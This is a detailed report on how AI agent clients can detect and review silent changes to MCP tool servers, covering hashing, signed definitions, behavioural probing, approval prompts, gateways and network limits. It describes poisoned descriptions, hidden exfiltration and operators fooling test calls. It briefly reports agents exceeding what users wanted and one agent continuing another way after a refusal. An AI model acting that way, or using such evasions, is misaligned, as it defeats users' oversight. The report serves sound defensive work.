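Sorting doesn't remove every harmless difference. Vercel's version, whose source code Socket reproduces, sorts field names but keeps lists in their original order, because order matters in some lists. If a server swaps two entries in a schema's list of required parameters, the hash changes even though the tool accepts exactly the same calls.

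The corrected spelling causes a false alarm that is harder to prevent, because a hash shows only that the text changed. To tell a spelling correction from a hidden instruction, someone has to compare the old and new text, so the client should store the full definition as well as its hash.

The added tool is the easiest of these updates to miss through a programming mistake. A client that loops over its stored hashes to check that each still matches will detect no change, because both approved tools are unchanged. To catch the added tool, the client has to loop over the tools the server now offers and refuse any without a stored hash.

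No definition hash can reveal the copied queries, because the client hashes the same text as before.

### Which fields go into the hash

A pin covers only the fields someone chose to include. jkelly-dev1 built a personal project, *hardened-mcp-server*, to measure this and found that hashing only what the approval window displays catches one of eight test cases. A client should therefore hash what the model receives, including any fields the window doesn't display.

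Pinning can miss changes to a tool's labels. Vercel's function hashes the description, input schema and title, and stores the result under the tool's name. It leaves out the labels that servers attach, such as "read-only". Yet the same documentation page offers a sample approval policy that runs a tool without asking if the server labels it read-only. A server's operator could relabel `delete_all_events` as read-only without changing its fingerprint, and an application that used both samples would stop asking for approval before running it. The documentation warns that labels are untrusted and tells developers to combine them with other controls. Adding the labels to the hash would be a simple fix.

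### Checking the whole list

Vercel's kit correctly flags added tools. A function called `fingerprintTools` produces the map of names and hashes, and `detectToolDrift` compares two such maps and returns the added, removed and changed tools. The AI SDK documentation shows developers how to run the comparison before passing any tools to the model. The functions don't store the approved map or block anything, so a developer who ignores the result has no protection.

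Keeping one hash per tool is better than keeping a single hash of the whole list, because a single hash doesn't show which tool changed. The single hash could also change when the server sends the same tools in a different order. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends a fixed order but doesn't require one. Tool lists can also differ between users, so the company may need a separate record for each kind of account.

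Pinning can miss a change that is already in the record it uses for comparison. *Tool Definition Pinning* documents an adapter that sits between clients and servers and treats every added, removed or altered tool as a change. It records the first list it shows in each session and compares later lists with that one. If the calendar's operator adds the sharing tool overnight, the adapter accepts it as part of the next morning's baseline. The documentation recommends starting a new session to accept a legitimate upgrade, but the adapter would also accept a hostile one this way. For an agent that runs for months, the company has to keep the approved record between sessions.

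The timing of the comparison matters too. mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?* describes a tool that stores an approved list in a signed file and checks the server against it whenever a developer changes the application's code. If the lists differ, the build fails. That suits a local server, whose updates usually arrive as code changes. But a remote server can change between builds, and a running agent would receive the new tools. DataStax therefore adds a weekly check of outside servers in one of its projects, although a change made the day after a check would go unexamined for six days.

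Comparing on every fetch avoids that gap and needs no extra requests, because the client is already fetching the list. Cached lists are not a serious problem, since a client that reuses a stored list shows the model definitions it has already checked. Servers built with the protocol's official Python kit give their lists a cache lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so clients normally have reason to fetch again.

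### Keeping a copy of the definitions

A client that stores the full definitions can also give the model those instead of the server's current ones. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* presents a program, `mcp-to-ai-sdk`, that writes a server's definitions into the application's own code. Developers choose which tools to include and can rewrite the descriptions. After that, the definitions change only when someone edits the code. ChatGPT's workspace snapshot works in much the same way.

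In the calendar example, the misspelling stays and search keeps working. A copy is safer than a hash that only triggers a warning, because a poisoned description never reaches the model.

But the calls still go to the live server, so the copied queries get through here as well. A copy can also go out of date unnoticed, as ChatGPT's snapshot does. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* warns that the agent may then receive data it wasn't built to handle. A developer can get the benefits of both methods by showing the model the copy and using hashes to detect when the live definitions differ from it.

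### ETDI and signed definitions

All of these methods leave the work to the customer. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that operators do part of it, using an extension to the Model Context Protocol called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The operator writes a tool definition with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, then signs it with a private key. The client uses the matching public key to check that the definition came from that operator and that nobody altered it on the way.

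The client then compares the definition with the last one the user approved. It requests approval if the version number is new, or if the content has changed under the approved version number, which it also logs as tampering. If the version number is lower than the approved one, the paper's sample code logs a warning and leaves any further action to local policy. Without such a policy, the code stores the older version as approved. That would be a poor default for a tool server like GitHub's, where going back one version would make new repositories public.

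Signing prevents impersonation, which a hash recorded at first contact can't do. If an attacker offers a tool called `search_events` with a perfect copy of the real description, the client can see that the signature is missing or comes from someone else. But a signature doesn't protect against the operator who holds the key. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the hostile version as well as the clean ones.

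ETDI describes a rug pull that pinning can miss. A user approves a wallpaper tool, and its operator later changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The operator keeps the version number at 1.0 to avoid a new approval. If the published definition also stays the same, the signature is valid, the hash matches and the client doesn't request approval again.

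Bhatt and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a tool's definition can include a hash of its API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts. Any change to the contract then forces a new version. This would expose a change that an honest operator forgot to mention in the tool's description. But the client cannot inspect the backend, so it would not detect a dishonest operator who changed the backend and left the old contract in place.

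The evidence for ETDI is a working prototype and a reasoned explanation of how it would block each attack. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks ETDI would stop, how much it would slow agents down, or whether users would read the approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that checks take time, that operators would have to guard their signing keys, and that the scheme needs wide adoption to be useful.

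The Model Context Protocol has not adopted anything similar. As of late November 2026, no title in its index of accepted and final proposals mentions signing or hashing tool definitions. Outside the project, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed definitions as a wrapper around the protocol's existing messages. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and Sharif published a second draft in August.

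### Comparing what a tool does

No record of a tool's definition can reveal changed behaviour, so the remaining option is to call the tool and check its answers. ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, does this systematically. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test calls from the tool's input schema, including extreme values and optional fields. It records the answers and removes details that change every time, such as timestamps. Later it repeats some or all of the calls and measures how much the new answers differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

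Some tools vary even when nobody has changed them, so the software has to allow for chance. It accepts the tool if the average difference is no more than

s + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

where s is how much the tool's answers varied at approval, m is the number of test calls, and δ is the tolerated chance of error, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. For a tool that didn't vary at approval, the limit is 0.06 with 512 calls, but 0.24 with 32 and 0.51 with seven. With a single call it is 1.36, which is more than the largest possible difference, so the software can never refuse such a tool.

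The formula also explains why rare changes get through. If an update alters one answer in twenty, the average difference can't exceed about 0.05, which is under the limit even with 512 calls. In a test with simulated changes of this size, 14 of 22 tools passed.

Chen and colleagues repeated their recorded calls to 59 tools on the 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though every recorded server version stayed the same. Three of them report weather and air quality, so their answers should vary. Another three were the tools that changed after the reinstall. The seventh recommends pages of AWS documentation. Its answers drifted, from a difference of 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server kept giving the same answers.

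None of the seven changes looked malicious, and none is known to have given an agent more power. They show that what a tool returns can change while its version number stays the same, but 7 in 59 doesn't measure how often permissions expand silently. When the researchers applied a 32-call version of ProbeID to the final set of answers, it refused only three of the seven. Three of the other four had only one recorded call.

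#### Protecting an agent from altered tools

The researchers also tested whether the check protects a working agent. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of test tasks for agents, and replaced four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing with altered copies. The names and definitions stayed the same, but some tools returned wrong values. The researchers also sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server to find out which values were wrong.

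| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Wrong values among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |

Two repetitions gave the same task counts. ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The benchmark's own score would not have revealed the problem, because it counted every task as a success even when the agent received wrong values.

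All the remaining wrong values came from two tools that passed every check, however many test calls the software made. The first calculates a property of a matrix that the user has stored under a name. The software made up names for its test calls, so the genuine and altered tools both replied that they couldn't find the matrix. The second converts units in batches. Its input format is so complicated that the software produced only seven different test calls, and none used a conversion that the researchers had altered. A person who knew the tools could have written better test calls for both.

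More test calls would not reveal side effects that never appear in the answer. If `search_events` copies each query to an analytics company and then returns the usual events, ProbeID finds no difference. It would presumably also miss the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent. To find such side effects, a company has to watch the server's network traffic, which it can do for a local server but not for a remote one.

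Test calls also have real effects, so testing `delete_all_events` on the staff calendar could delete everyone's appointments. Even `search_events` would return different results each week as people made appointments, so the company would need a separate test calendar with fixed contents. Chen and colleagues used only read-only tools on the real servers and recommend a resettable test environment for anything else.

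The full check used about 500 calls for each decision, which can take minutes on a slow remote server. A simpler comparison, which counts any difference in an answer as a complete mismatch, did about as well with 32 calls per decision. It left 8 of 16 tasks affected and needed about 8,400 test calls instead of 126,000. It suits tools that should always return the same answer, such as calculators, better than search tools.

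A hostile operator could also learn to recognise the test calls and answer them honestly. Using a secret, random selection of test calls for each check makes this harder. But the operator of a remote server sees every call, and could work out most of the set over many checks.

### Missed fixes and broken tools

The main objection to pinning is that it also preserves faults. For example, Vercel's own client lets developers list the tools that a model may see, but according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/mcp@1.0.49*, a server could get around the list by naming a tool `constructor` or `toString`. These names exist on every JavaScript object, so the check treated them as approved. Version 1.0.49 fixed the fault, but a developer who had pinned an earlier version for safety would still have it.

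Critics also point out that pinned definitions stop working when a live server changes. This is mostly a problem with remote servers, because a pinned local package contains both the code and the definitions, so the two always match. Late fixes are mostly a problem with local packages, where the customer decides when new code runs. On a remote server, a fix protects every customer as soon as the operator deploys it, whatever definitions they have pinned.

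For local packages, a company can wait a few days before installing a new release in case it turns out to be malicious. A two-day wait would have avoided Postman's infected packages and Cyberhaven's malicious browser extension, which were both gone within about a day. The hostile version of postmark-mcp entered a public vulnerability database nine days after its release, so avoiding it might have required a wait of nine or ten days. No reasonable wait would have helped against the ShadyPanda extensions, which went undetected for more than a year after their harmful update.

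Short delays work best against stolen accounts and infected builds, because the real publisher soon notices them. Four incidents are too few to determine the best delay, and two of them involved browser extensions. Each extra day of delay also leaves the company exposed to faults that the new release fixes, and attackers can find those faults by reading the release notes.

That is the reason for making exceptions for urgent fixes. If a release repairs a fault that attackers are already using, waiting is probably more dangerous than installing it. The exception should depend on a warning from someone other than the publisher, such as an entry in a public vulnerability database. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen account could skip the delay by calling the malicious release an urgent security fix. (Who should approve such an exception is a separate question.)

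With remote servers, how much breaks depends on how the client handles a mismatch. The adapter described in *Tool Definition Pinning* can reject the whole request or hide only the tools that changed. If it hides only those tools, a corrected spelling in `search_events` removes the agent's calendar search but leaves its other tools available. A client that gives the model a stored copy of the definitions would keep calendar search too, and calls would fail only after an incompatible change, such as a new required parameter.

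Operators can prevent those failures by running the old and new versions at separate addresses and announcing when the old one will close. Customers then have time to review the new version while the old one keeps working. The protocol doesn't require this. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a formal deprecation policy with the July revision, but the policy covers features of the protocol, not the tools that servers offer. Vercel observes that servers often change without any version numbers.

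With parallel versions, the company also has only the operator's promise to rely on. It can pin the old address and definitions, but the operator still controls the code behind them and must keep changing it to fix security faults.

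## How can changes be reviewed without stopping updates?

A company can install updates and still hold back the new powers they bring. When the calendar server's operator releases a new version, the office agent can keep using the approved version of `search_events` while `share_calendar_publicly` stays off. Someone then has to find the few changes that need a decision and show them to a person who will read them.

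### From inventory to expiry

Review starts with an inventory that lists each server, its address or package version, its approved tools and the credential they use. Each server also needs an owner who knows what the agent is for. An administrator can see that the calendar server has gained a sharing tool, but the office manager is more likely to know whether anyone wants public calendars.

| Step | Who does it |
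|---|---|
| Keep the inventory current | Software |
| Name an owner for each server | A person |
| Compare each new tool list with the approved one | Software |
| Sort the changes by consequence | Software, with a person for unclear cases |
| Try the new version on a test account | Software, using tests that a person wrote |
| Approve or refuse new powers | The owner |
| Roll back a bad update | Software, once a person decides |
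| Switch off unused tools | Software, with exceptions the owner sets |

Dartmouth, a US college, already reviews each Claude connector before staff can use it, which can take up to two weeks. An approved connector needs no further review "unless the app's scope changes". That rule depends on somebody noticing the change. If "scope" means the credential's permissions, a new tool that works under the old permissions wouldn't trigger another review.

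Software can detect when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype that sits between a client and a local server and compares a tool's old and new input schemas, much as AWS compares edited policies. If a tool has started to accept a wider range of inputs, the prototype hides it and refuses calls to it. Changes that only narrow a tool's inputs are let through. A typical decision took 22 milliseconds and the slowest took about ten seconds, so this step need not delay an update.

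The comparison is hard to get right. An earlier version of the prototype let through 27 of the 330 changes that added power in a benchmark. Most of the 27 removed a field that was required or had a default value, which let the server choose the value itself. A later version fixed this.

The tests need a machine that stays the same, as well as a test calendar with fixed contents. When Chen and colleagues repeated their test calls after 69 days, one file tool gave completely different answers because something had changed on their own computer, which a reviewer could easily have mistaken for a change in the server.

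Rolling back a local package means reinstalling the earlier version. The company should record which old versions are still acceptable, because Shen and colleagues describe an attack that forces clients back to a version with a known fault. With a remote server, the company may only be able to switch off the tool or revoke the credential. Changes to settings can also take effect late. For example, Anthropic's Managed Agents applies a changed tool configuration only to new sessions, so the company also has to end the running ones. Rollback can't undo the exposure of data that has already been copied, such as a staff calendar.

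The owner or someone on call could approve an urgent security fix the same day but keep any new tools in the same update turned off. The company then gets the fix without having to review the new tools in a hurry.

Expiry works like Android's removal of permissions from unused apps. If the agent hasn't called a tool for, say, 90 days, the client switches the tool off and tells the owner. A tool used only once a year, such as one for closing the annual accounts, would need an exception.

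### Sorting changes by consequence

Most changes don't deserve the same attention as a tool that publishes staff calendars. A company could sort them like this:

| Kind of change | Calendar example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower inputs | `search_events` accepts fewer characters | The client accepts it and logs it |
| Wording only | The operator corrects "calender" | The agent keeps the old text until the owner reads the difference in a weekly batch |
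| New read access | `search_events` gains an `owner` parameter | The owner decides |
| New write access | `share_calendar_publicly` | The owner decides after a test |
| New destination for data | `preview_link` | The owner and a security reviewer decide, looking at the agent's other tools too |

The rows for narrower inputs and wording carry some risk. Ameur and colleagues point out that a server can hide a change in behaviour behind a narrower schema or an edited description, and their rule allows both. Keeping the old description until someone reads the new one at least guards against a poisoned description.

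A language model can do some of the sorting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label tools by what they do, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many of them deliberately difficult, the model agreed with human labellers on the main action 90% of the time, but matched the full set of labels for only 69% of the tools.

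The errors matter most when software acts on the labels. Yan simulated a user who had banned one category of action, and the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person cut this to 11%. The action labels also changed between runs for half of a small group of difficult tools. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

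One way to use such a model safely is to let it move changes only down the table, towards closer review. The owner still sees a new parameter found by the schema comparison, even if the model classifies it as harmless. If the comparison finds only new wording but the model flags a possible hidden instruction, the change goes to a security reviewer.

### How much work would 50 servers make?

The registry gives a rough idea. Bharti measured 2.04 description changes per 1,000 entries a day, and a median of 1.47% of records changing in any field each day. For 50 servers over 30 days, that gives:

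50 × 0.00204 × 30 ≈ 3 changed descriptions

50 × 0.0147 × 30 ≈ 22 changed records

These numbers sound easy to manage, but, as Kraishan notes, registry records contain no tool definitions. They only stand in for live tool lists.

A second estimate uses the tool lists that servers returned in the package study by Ameur and colleagues. Over 21 months and 39 packages, a client that held back every new tool and every altered definition would have made 2,911 approval requests. A client that held back every new tool, but existing tools only if their inputs might accept more than before, would have made 1,552. Scaled to 50 servers, that is about 178 or 95 requests a month. If each took five minutes to review, which is only a guess, the work would take roughly 15 or 8 hours a month.

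The second estimate is also shaky, because the sample was small and a few servers produced many of the changes. But it more closely measures what a reviewer would see, and it suggests that the registry figures greatly underestimate how many decisions a reviewer would have to make.

Grouping related changes into one request would help more than a cleverer rule. A client that asks about each tool separately would have asked 37 questions about the phone-automation server's two new file-path parameters, although the reviewer had only one decision to make. The sample works out to about 35 updates a month for 50 servers, and some of those would change no tools, so an owner with one or two servers might get a grouped request about once a month.

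Ameur and colleagues warn that even their shorter list of 645 questions about existing tools would "still invite rubber-stamping". They didn't test this on real users.

### How carefully do people approve?

The evidence on asking users to approve individual calls is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Users were not necessarily careless, since most of the commands were presumably safe.

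An experiment in the newer article is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the result in support of a new default setting. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, the testers caught so little that developers at work would have to do far better for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

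Other studies suggest why people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Vendors that treat repeated approval as a preference may therefore be misreading their users.

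Rules set in advance don't necessarily stop people from approving actions they should reject. In Yan's user study, 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the assistant was working. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action.

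That comparison is imperfect, because participants with rules were asked only about actions they hadn't already allowed or banned, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. But even in the most cautious group, a fifth of participants let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the office's staff would probably agree to publish a calendar if the request appeared in the middle of another task.

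These studies all concern tool calls, not tool updates. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which hints that people do better with fewer, larger questions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. A monthly request that shows the calendar's owner the old and new tools side by side is more like a plan than like one of many permission requests in an afternoon.

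### What automatic approval does to "ask first"

A client's default of asking about new tools doesn't protect users who have turned prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In August 2026, it also made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In that mode, a classifier, rather than a person, judges actions.

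The effect on a new tool depends on whether "ask" is merely the default or a written rule. In its guide to permissions for the Agent SDK, the kit for building agents on Claude Code, Anthropic explains that the mode applies after deny and ask rules but before allow rules. For `share_calendar_publicly`, that gives:

| Setting | What happens when the agent calls the tool |
|---|---|
| Default mode, no rule for the tool | The client asks |
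| Auto mode, no rule for the tool | The classifier decides |
| Bypass mode, no rule for the tool | The call runs |
| Bypass mode, with an ask rule that matches the tool | The client asks |
| Bypass mode, where the organisation has set this connector tool to "ask" | The client asks |
| "Don't ask" mode, no rule for the tool | The client refuses the call |

The last setting suits agents that run overnight. The developer lists the approved tools, and any action that would normally require a request for approval fails instead of waiting for an answer.

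Auto mode still applies ordinary allow rules before the classifier. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but an approval for the whole calendar server presumably isn't that broad. In that case, the new sharing tool would run without review by a person or the classifier. A company that moves to auto mode should therefore look for server-wide approvals it granted before the switch.

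### Can a model review the change instead?

Models do some review work better than tired people. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. It did worse in the earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

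Judging one call is a different task from judging an update that will affect every later call. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on reviewing updates. The model rejected 98.3% of malicious updates with readable code and passed all 100 harmless ones, at about half a US cent per review. It missed most malicious updates when the code was concealed. A company could refuse packages whose code nobody can read, although some honest publishers conceal their code to protect it.

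Customers usually can't review a remote server's code. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested tools that behaved harmfully while their descriptions and results looked normal. Scanners that read descriptions, and models that read records of the agent's actions, missed almost all of them. Leading models that read the network traffic caught many more but raised a lot of false alarms.

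A model is useful for explaining readable changes and flagging suspicious ones, but its approval shouldn't be enough to enable a tool that can publish, delete or send data.

### Limits that hold when review fails

Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. Limits outside the model and the approval window are more dependable because they apply whichever approach the agent takes.

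The simplest safeguard for the office agent is a credential that can read events but not change them or their sharing settings. The calendar service will then block the agent from publishing a calendar, even if every reviewer missed the new tool. If a service doesn't offer narrow scopes, a separate read-only account has the same effect.

A gateway is a program that all of the agent's tool calls must pass through. Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, describes its gateway in *MCP access policies*. Once an administrator turns enforcement on, the gateway denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. In the main example, a server can register only if both its name and address match the approved ones. The agent may then call that server's read-only tools, and an additional rule requires confirmation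 for its other tools.

This would stop an unlabelled sharing tool, since the gateway treats a tool without a label as able to write. It would still let through a sharing tool with a false "read-only" label, and `preview_link` with a correct one. A company that wants to block both needs a gateway that passes only the tools the company has named.

The documentation describes other gaps. The confirmation request doesn't show the arguments of the call, and a client running unattended can answer it automatically. Denied tools may still appear in the list the agent receives, so a poisoned description could reach the model even though the tool can't run. To withdraw approval from a server, an administrator has to write one rule to block new registrations and others to block continued use. Local servers started through the gateway run outside Docker's sandbox, though an administrator can forbid them.

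Network limits can stop data from leaving by an unexpected route. In its May 2026 guidance on MCP, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends an outgoing proxy that allows only specified addresses and methods. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that runs automatically when developers build a server and suggests similar limits for files, such as sharing only the necessary folders and making them read-only.

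The table shows how far each limit would help with three changes to the calendar server.

| Limit | `share_calendar_publicly` | `preview_link` | Hidden copies of search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credential | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Gateway that passes only named tools | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Network filter around a local server | No effect, because the call goes to the calendar service | Stops it for sites not on the list | Stops them for addresses not on the list |
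| Network filter around the client of a remote server | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row is the weak point. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, so the customer's filter can't stop it from fetching web pages or copying queries. Even a local server can send the wrong data to a permitted address. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent were ordinary emails, so a filter that allowed the email service would probably have let them through.

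### What registries and server authors could add

Customers have to reconstruct changes that the operator already knows about. The simplest improvement would be for registries to store tool definitions with each version of a server. Anyone could then compare two versions before connecting to either, though a remote server might still offer tools that differ from its listing. Shen and colleagues also propose signed definitions and a permanent, unalterable log of tool changes.

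When a server moves to another host, a registry could treat it as a new server and ask customers for consent again. Kraishan found 370 such moves among 21,643 servers over about eleven months, so a company with 50 typical servers would get roughly one extra request a year. Most of the moves would be harmless, but answering one more request a year is worth it to catch a takeover.

Reviewers should also check names that disappear from the registry and later return. Bharti counted 778 cases in 89 days. Most of the records returned unchanged, probably after a technical fault, but 43 came back different. The data don't show whether any of the names had changed owners. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, which a stranger would need to control to reuse the name.

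Server authors could publish each change in a form that software can read. An entry for the sharing tool might be:

```
{"tool": "share_calendar_publicly", "change": "added",
 "effect": "write", "data_goes_to": "public internet",
 "required_scope": "calendar.sharing"}
```

No such standard exists for tool servers, and the field names here are invented. The client would still compare the tool lists itself, because a dishonest operator could leave an entry out. But an accurate entry would show what the tool affects and where the data goes, which schemas describe poorly. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes a fuller record for software components in general, including those in robots. Each version would include its permissions, expected behaviour and rollback instructions, and the system would check these before an upgrade.

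### Published guidance and its evidence

The NSA guidance says that a trusted server can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without anyone's approval, and that users often don't know. It recommends keeping an inventory with version histories, granting minimal permissions, isolating tools and logging every call with its parameters. It also advises caution about letting agents discover tools at runtime, unless the client can check where the tools come from or whether the agent may use them.

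The guidance is less specific about what to do when a known server changes. It recommends regular scans that report what has changed since the last one, but these look for new or altered servers on the company's network. They wouldn't necessarily show that an approved calendar server had gained a tool.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes permissions that grow over time, poisoned tools and tampering with dependencies in its beta top ten for MCP. A summary by Practical DevSecOps, a training company, recommends making permissions expire automatically, reviewing access every three months, and hashing tool descriptions so that any change triggers a new prompt. Because an agent can use a new tool within minutes, the quarterly review makes sense only alongside the hashes.

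Neither the NSA nor OWASP reports how well its advice works, and no published study compares organisations that follow it with those that don't. The available tests cover individual safeguards, such as schema comparison, classifiers and approval prompts. A useful trial would give several companies the same server updates, some with added powers, and count how many reached a working agent under each company's process.
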